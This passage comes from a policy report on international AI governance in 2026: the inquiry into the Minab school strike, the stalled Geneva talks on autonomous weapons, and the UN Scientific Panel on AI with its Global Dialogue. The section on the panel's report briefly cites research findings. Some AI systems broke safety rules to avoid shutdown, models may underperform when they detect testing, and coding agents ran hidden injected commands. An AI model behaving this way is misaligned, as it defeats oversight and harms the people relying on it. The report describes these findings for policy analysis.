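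The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. In June, senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the findings (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, lawmakers publicly demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay closed until after the 3 November elections. Wartime secrecy could justify withholding parts of such a report, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, it does not explain why the delay was timed to an election.

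Most public information about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from leaks. Most accounts begin with an outdated record. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military's information about it had not. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes years earlier, but others missed the note and the computer systems did not share information.

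The sources disagree more about the role of AI. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison with older images. The partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with staff cuts and old imagery.

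Both accounts could be true. People may have failed to update the record, and software may then have carried the error into a strike plan faster than anyone could question it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Such errors also happen without AI. Crootof recalls US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. But in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence for the claim that Maven has made targeting more accurate or less harmful.

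Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded from the available analyses that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. A developer's published safety framework offers little protection in war if the developer cannot find out how an army used its model.

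The United States had endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul as well as its own declaration, all under the previous administration. Its own declaration gives investigators several things to examine:

- whether defence personnel could audit the data behind the target list, including the age of each record;
- whether anyone had tested Maven for the use the military made of it that day;
- whether the people approving targets had the training to doubt a recommendation;
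- whether any safeguard could have caught the mistake before launch.

The A Coruña text, which Washington had just declined to endorse, goes further. It recommends that states use audit trails and consider clear procedures for investigations after an operation, and it treats fatigue as a factor in deciding how closely humans should be involved.

The Pentagon may have examined all of this. It opened an investigation, but no declaration requires it to publish the result, so the United States could have complied fully with its own declaration without telling the public anything. Trump's denial also helps little in judging the norm on military AI, because it suggests that a government does not want to be seen as having bombed a school, and the norm against bombing schools is far older than AI.

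The public still does not know who or what put the school on the target list, how long anyone spent reviewing it, what officials meant by overreliance on AI, or whether US forces have since changed how they use Maven. The other states that endorsed the American declaration agreed to learn from one another's experience, but unless Washington has briefed them privately, they have no official findings to learn from.

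## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and unlike the declarations on military AI, these talks could end in a treaty. They take place under the CCW, a 1980 convention on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties add rules by writing protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The fifth and latest protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after wars.

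In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. They asked a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

### What an autonomous weapon is

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person switches the weapon on, but its sensors and software determine what it hits. The user may know only that it will attack anything in a certain area that resembles, say, a tank.

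The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, uses a narrower definition. Its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version the group agreed in September 2026 excludes attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A treaty built on this definition would therefore probably not cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve.

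Campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but states have never agreed what that means. At a minimum, it seems to require that someone who understands the weapon decides where, for how long and against what it may operate, and can stop it if something goes wrong. A joint working paper by states that were ready to negotiate, published by UNODA (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves armed forces more discretion. For example, a ship's defensive gun has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, so control might consist of deciding when to switch it on.

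The ICRC proposes to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. It would ban weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict, such as one whose definition of a target keeps changing after launch. It would also ban weapons that target people directly, such as a drone that searches for human shapes. A drone that attacks only radar stations would stay legal, with limits on where and for how long it could search.

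### Thirteen years of mandates

The parties first took up the subject in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and three such meetings took place between 2014 and 2016. They then set up the formal expert group, which in 2019 agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

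In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate. The wording allowed the experts to work on the instrument's contents without deciding whether it would be a treaty, voluntary guidelines or something in between.

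The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it between sessions. By the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, had counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session, and by September the total was 76. Seventy of these were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

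The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript, the chair calls the process "demanding and often challenging". According to 日本時事新聞, the agreed elements provide that a state should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the area and the duration of use. The state should also be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", a principle the experts had already agreed in 2019.

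The final text contains no bans. The ICRC complained that the experts had confirmed general principles of the law of war without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped despite wide support. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reports that some participants in an online consultation in January had already noticed that earlier wording on predictability and reliability had disappeared. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the September session, who told the Washington Post, "It was death by a thousand paper cuts," and reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed for the cuts.

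### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The group's mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what came next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, proposed a slower timetable. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Schialer's proposal kept the draft protocol but moved the deadline to 2028, with 15 days of negotiation a year. Five days later, Schialer and the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, began consulting governments privately.

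The United States published a rival plan on 4 November. It proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed in the conference's last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, and much of the account depends on what people said about a closed meeting, but Thöni has confirmed the most important change.

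| Text | What the experts would do | What they would produce | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate | A protocol, in 2027 | |
| Chair's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol, by 2028 | One more year |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Square brackets around every operative part |
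| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument | No "negotiate" and no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

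On Thursday someone revived the 2023 wording, "consider and formulate", which would have sent the experts back to where they started. The term "framework protocol", which appeared on Friday afternoon, puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. According to Løvold, the changes made on Friday night were concessions by the states that wanted a treaty, which were trying to win over Russia and the United States. Those states kept "the presumption of a protocol" for a while, then gave that up too.

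By 2:00 the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase comes almost word for word from the convention's full title. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Thöni said afterwards that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

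The adopted mandate is also a compromise in its details. The experts must report in 2028, as the chair had proposed, but they will meet for only ten days a year, which was the United States' proposal. They must work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states implement it, and whether it needs to develop. They must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

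This is some progress since 2023, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). But the group also has to adopt its recommendation by consensus, so any state that objected to a treaty in 2026 can object again in 2028.

### How a few states blocked the rest

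Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates the count. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and a government can be open to a treaty without supporting one.

Many states may have been willing to accept a new protocol without actively supporting it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both can be true if some of these governments would have accepted a protocol they did not want.

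According to Automated Decision Research, 130 states have at some time supported a binding instrument in general terms, far more than the 76 that were ready to start from the experts' text. The largest count comes from the General Assembly's First Committee, which voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, on 29 October 2026 to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A government that wanted only guidelines could vote for this wording because it does not require the instrument to be binding.

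On any of these counts, a majority vote in Geneva would probably have started negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, even on procedure. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that this practice has "shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) quotes Issar's article.

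The consensus rule helps some objectors more than others. In principle, Austria could have blocked "elaborate" just as Russia blocked "negotiate". But without an agreed text, the expert group would have lapsed and the talks would have ended. States that wanted a treaty would have lost their forum, which would have mattered very little to a state content with the present law. So the majority kept making concessions. Stop Killer Robots had advised against this, calling any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

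### The case against a new treaty

The American argument deserves a fair hearing because it does not depend on a wish to escape the law. The law of war already requires every attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. The United States said in its working paper that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons need further legal limits. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. A missile that can recognise a bus and turn away, for example, is less dangerous to civilians than one that cannot.

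The United States also makes the practical argument that governments can apply guidelines without waiting for parliaments to ratify them, and can revise them as technology and military practice change. A treaty written in 2027 around the drones of 2026 might ban something useful or miss something dangerous.

Russia agrees that existing law covers these weapons. Jurist notes that Russia also relied on its 2024 working paper, which argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. That reasonably describes what the CCW has always done, though Russia used the argument to resist even the word "negotiate".

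Most governments at the conference replied that existing law was not designed for targeting decisions made by machines. The law assumes that a person judges, at the time, whether someone is a fighter or whether a strike justifies the harm it would cause. When a drone chooses its target an hour after launch, the commander has to make those judgements in advance, for situations not yet seen. General principles do not settle how much the commander must foresee. A court could decide after a disaster, but engineers need an answer while designing the weapon.

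Either a binding rule or a good guideline could supply that answer. The American preference for guidelines is less persuasive because states already have several, including the United States' own 2023 declaration. The chief merit of guidelines is speed, so it is also hard to see why a first version should take until the end of 2029. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

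Russia and the United States should be considered separately. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time, while the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Løvold sees less difference and holds both responsible for weakening the text. Neither account includes a Russian reply. The United States might have accepted a stronger mandate if Russia had, but because Russia objected, the United States never had to say whether it would.

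### What nobody outside can check

The claim that existing law suffices relies heavily on weapon reviews. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law. The United States has not joined that protocol, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States are not required to publish their reviews and rarely do.

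Governments have good reasons to keep their weapons reviews secret. An enemy could learn from a serious review which objects the weapon mistakes for targets and in what weather or light its sensors fail. But because of the secrecy, nobody outside can tell whether a review has ever stopped or changed an autonomous weapon, so governments that trust the present system are asking others to trust it without seeing the evidence.

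A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify, because autonomy is a property of software. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a pilot's approval for each shot. A software update could remove that requirement without changing the drone's appearance. Even the wreckage might not show whether a person or the software chose the target. An inspector would have to read the code and the mission records, which is close to the worst case in Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control.

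States could ban autonomous weapons without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which had 111 parties in May 2026, has no inspectors. It is usually counted as a success because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it in war. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that autonomous weapons "are already in use and being further developed", so a state that gave them up would have to trust its enemies to do the same, with no way to check.

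Still, fear of exposing secrets does not seem to have decided the outcome in November. No inspection clause was under discussion, and the published American objections would apply equally to a weapon whose code was public. Secrecy would matter more if the experts ever discussed how parties would show compliance.

### Campaigners and closed doors

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, has done much of the counting that shows there is a majority. It also lobbies governments. In an August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to ensure that the experts' text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened" and, like the seven states, called for a one-year deadline for a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned four days before the conference that failure would leave civilians "dangerously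 exposed".

The ICRC has special standing because states have given it a role in protecting people in war. It supplied legal content along with its appeals. In a working paper for the last expert session, the ICRC said the draft was already a sufficient basis for treaty talks and listed what it would add. On 25 August, its president and the UN Secretary-General issued a joint appeal for negotiations.

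Observers, including civil society, can normally attend and address the formal meetings. The expert group's chair also held an online consultation for them in January 2026. They had less chance to speak at the parties' 2025 annual meeting, which skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

In November 2026 Russia started the first dispute of the conference by trying to restrict observers' right to speak. It wanted to limit them to a single slot at the end of the day, require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and stop the whole slot if any state complained. Russia was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and has used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia called that an abuse of the EU's status. Ireland answered that the conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over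 what observers said, and the United States and Britain also objected.

The dispute had already prevented two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before. On 16 November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda too, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it discussed the mandate without them.

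Campaigners could do little about the most important wording, because delegates settled it in a closed meeting during the last night. Some governments were also excluded. On the final day, the delegation from Egypt, which has signed the CCW but never ratified it, shouted at the chair over the exclusion of states that are not parties to the convention.

The campaign has nevertheless helped win over a large majority of governments. The ICRC called their support at the conference "a strong signal", although it regretted the missed opportunity. More persuasion of the same kind would not have changed the result, because the rules let one state block the other 127.

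### Leaving the convention

Supporters of a treaty could pursue one outside the CCW. The General Assembly can vote to open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or a group of willing governments could write a treaty on their own. In the October resolution, the Assembly's First Committee instead sent the subject back to the CCW.

The model for a separate treaty is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, so reluctant states could not block it. Those governments signed the treaty 14 months later. States used a similar process for cluster munitions in 2008. Just before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a similar "parallel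 process".

The main objection to a binding treaty is that the leading military powers would stay out. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty. In a 2024 statement, Japan called for "effective rules" rather than binding ones, and said that states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 describes the worry from Japan's position, which is that a treaty would bind Japan but not the United States or armed neighbours such as North Korea, Russia and China if they remained outside it.

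Part of this objection also applies to the CCW, since Russia could help write a protocol there and then never join it. But the main powers would at least have accepted a CCW text, which would make it more awkward for them to reject the norm later. Whether this advantage is worth years of delay depends on how likely they are to accept a text with any content, and the events of the night of 20 November were discouraging.

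Landmines offer evidence for both sides. The United States stayed outside the treaty but almost stopped using anti-personnel mines, so the norm seems to have influenced at least one government that hadn't joined. But the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Russia has laid them there in large numbers. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they no longer wanted to be without a weapon that their most dangerous neighbour was using.

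Autonomous weapons are probably a harder case than landmines. Many of the mines that killed civilians in the 1990s lay in poor countries whose governments were willing to give them up, so a treaty could help there without the great powers. An army facing Russian drones has a stronger reason to keep its own. A separate treaty might still do some good by defining which weapons are unacceptable and discouraging companies in member states from making or selling them.

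States that want a treaty could draft one elsewhere without leaving the CCW, and could still attend when its expert group meets again on 1 March 2027. The risk is that reluctant governments would then cite the other process as a reason to do nothing in Geneva.

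## The UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly deals with civilian AI separately from weapons, and it can act without every state's consent. In August 2025 it created two bodies, neither of which may deal with military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, summarises AI research once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to every member state.

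### From two resolutions to two bodies

On 21 March 2024, the Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, written by the United States. It promoted safe and trustworthy systems as an aid to development, and covered only non-military systems. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Both passed without a vote, so neither power blocked the other's text.

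In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the compact, governments agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue but did not decide how either would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those details, which began in January 2025.

The exclusion of military AI broadened with each draft. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used "non-military domain" only to describe the subject of the compact. The third draft, published on 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth, dated 17 July, extended it to the two bodies' later work.

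That wording remained almost unchanged in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain", and they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The limit on the bodies' activities matters most to the scientists, because if it had covered only the resolution, they could have argued that their own studies might go further.

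### What the limit gained and what it left out

The limit probably made agreement easier, because no government had to fear that a UN panel would ask about its armed forces, and diplomats could settle the text with little involvement from defence ministries. American behaviour that day fits this explanation. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, although, according to the United Nations, it cast the only vote against another text at the same meeting, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

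The two bodies therefore cannot examine autonomous weapons or software that recommends targets. The panel also reads the limit as excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. It can study whether AI would help a criminal group make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help an army do so.

The limit on the panel's mandate depends on a system's purpose, which makes it awkward to apply to frontier models because they have many purposes. The panel's first report described how Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely trusted operating system. Possible military uses of the same ability were outside the panel's mandate. The Security Council, which discussed AI in September 2026, has no such restriction.

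The limit is in one respect narrower than the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's treaty, because it does not mention intelligence agencies or the police. The panel has written about governments' use of AI for mass surveillance.

### Who would control the scientists

Governments also argued about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a light supervisory role and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Governments widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, and they wanted to limit the role of UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money. Governments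 could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should set its own rules.

Oweke compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel reports every year, and no government approves its text. This makes it faster and more independent, but governments can more easily disown its findings.

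The Secretary-General invites applications under published criteria and recommends 40 people to the General Assembly, which appoints them for three years. The list must balance regions, disciplines and the sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. WTOP reported that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel.

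The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

### The American objection

The General Assembly voted on the appointments on 12 February 2026, after the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointments, while American allies in Europe and Asia supported them.

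Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

The complaint about transparency has some basis. The resolution requires published selection criteria, but nobody has to explain why one candidate was chosen over another. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the panel can only summarise research and must not prescribe policy. The US government may still worry that other governments will use the panel's findings to justify rules later. The panel lent this worry some support in July by calling a UN platform for talks between governments and AI developers "one promising option".

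The United States also urged the UN to return to its core missions, beginning with international peace and security. That criticism is odd, since governments had barred the panel from studying military AI. But the American delegate said AI would decide "economic and strategic competition" in this century. If the United States sees civilian AI as a strategic asset too, it still has reason for caution even though the panel does not study military AI.

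### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members summarised existing research and ran no experiments. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe the report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect each member to endorse every point. In several places they relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

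The panel's main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Safety is harder to test than mathematics. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late.

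The panel is particularly concerned about agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. In the laboratory, some systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. In one study, attackers hid commands in material that widely used coding agents would read, and the agents ran them in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

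Very few countries could do much about this directly. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable new models in 2025. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

The benefits also depend heavily on local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and thousands kept their sight because clinics were already there to treat them. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

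The panel is less convincing on jobs. It cites an American study that found a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the two studies also looked at different groups of workers, which could explain much of the gap.

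### What the panel could not see

The panel does not mention asking any company or government for unpublished information, and the resolution gives it no right to such information, so it can only point out what is missing.

| Missing evidence | Why the panel lacks it |
|---|---|
| Full results of safety tests on frontier models | Developers design most tests, and government experts mainly receive what developers choose to share |
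| Signs of dishonesty inside closed models | Outside evaluators would need deeper access to the models' inner workings |
| Comparable figures on how many people use AI | Companies publish separate counts, with no comparable total |
| Effects on productivity and wages | Statisticians need more access to developers' data, and some effects may not have appeared yet |
| How far AI helps non-state groups to cause a pandemic | Researchers understand the extent of the risk poorly |
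| Military uses | The resolution excludes them |

Some of these gaps would remain even if everyone cooperated, since nobody yet knows how AI will affect wages over ten years. But the first two exist largely because companies keep the information private. The panel concludes that confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Governments may hold evidence about biological risks that they have good reason to keep secret. IAEA nuclear inspectors can receive sensitive information in confidence, but the resolution sets up no similar procedure for the Scientific Panel. A government with an alarming test result could share it with the panel only by trusting 40 people from 37 countries to keep it secret. The panel also expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, which may widen the gap between what governments know and what the panel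 can review.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers, and over 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher totals of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

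The Scientific Panel presented its report on the first morning. Governments then made statements, followed by speakers from companies, universities and civil society. Thematic sessions covered the effects of AI on society, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety and human rights. Government statements resumed on the second afternoon, beginning with Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger.

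In January the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, warned against "two days of scripted national statements" in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The organisers avoided that by limiting the time for statements. The programme gave governments two hours on the first day, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), and another 90 minutes on the second, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. If all 163 delegations had shared that time equally, each would have had about 77 seconds.

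Civil society had better access to the dialogue than to the closed drafting group for the Council of Europe's treaty. The resolution describes the dialogue as a meeting of governments "and all relevant stakeholders". The organisers took written suggestions beforehand and invited outside groups to apply to co-chair thematic sessions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, rights groups, investors and academics, reports that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other type of stakeholder.

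Five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples were under-represented and that outsiders had few chances to talk directly with governments. Their requests included help with visas, confirmation for everyone placed on the speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Participants at a related event, whose comments the Global Network Initiative also published, complained that UN meetings on AI give people a place to speak but no way to trace how their contributions affect the outcome.

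The coalitions also asked the co-chairs to support bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses of AI, including systems that "enable lethal force". The dialogue could hardly have discussed a ban on military uses. Campaigners have to take that demand to the autonomous weapons talks, where Russia soon challenged observers' right to speak.

### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary, which commits nobody, on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging:

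- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and acquire real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries benefit, so poorer ones need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children need particular protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

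None of these would oblige a state or company to test a model, disclose a result or hold back a release. The co-chairs also acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Governments' statements in Geneva suggest that even the agreement on human rights is weak. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compares these statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the statements of the Group of 77, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. This omission does not prove opposition, since a bloc's statement includes only what all its members can accept. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it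 in February. The scholars found more agreement on access to AI technology, but very little in the statements about where states might prevent AI from endangering peace and security.

### The road to September 2027

On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They will lead the second dialogue on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, where the Scientific Panel will present its next annual report. The panel has also begun publishing shorter briefs on single subjects.

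The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors. They must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The resolution does not define "common understandings" or specify how governments would adopt them.

Negotiators had considered a firmer outcome than common understandings, which could be a few general paragraphs. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the June 2025 draft called for a separate resolution on AI governance before the review. That resolution would not have been binding either, but governments would have had to negotiate and endorse an exact text.

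Consensus has also become harder to reach and no longer looks like the normal result. The Assembly adopted its 2024 and 2025 resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. Two states then voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, and the Russian draft divided the committee in November, though these votes concerned different questions.

The resolution also allows the Assembly to decide at the review whether to continue or end the panel and the dialogue, although the current panel members' terms run until February 2029.

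### Whether everyone should be in the room

The usual argument for a universal forum is legitimacy. A country that had no part in making a rule has less reason to enforce it, and most countries were absent from the smaller forums. Those countries also bear some of the risk. A government without a frontier company cannot set limits on frontier models, but criminals can use those models against its hospitals and banks.

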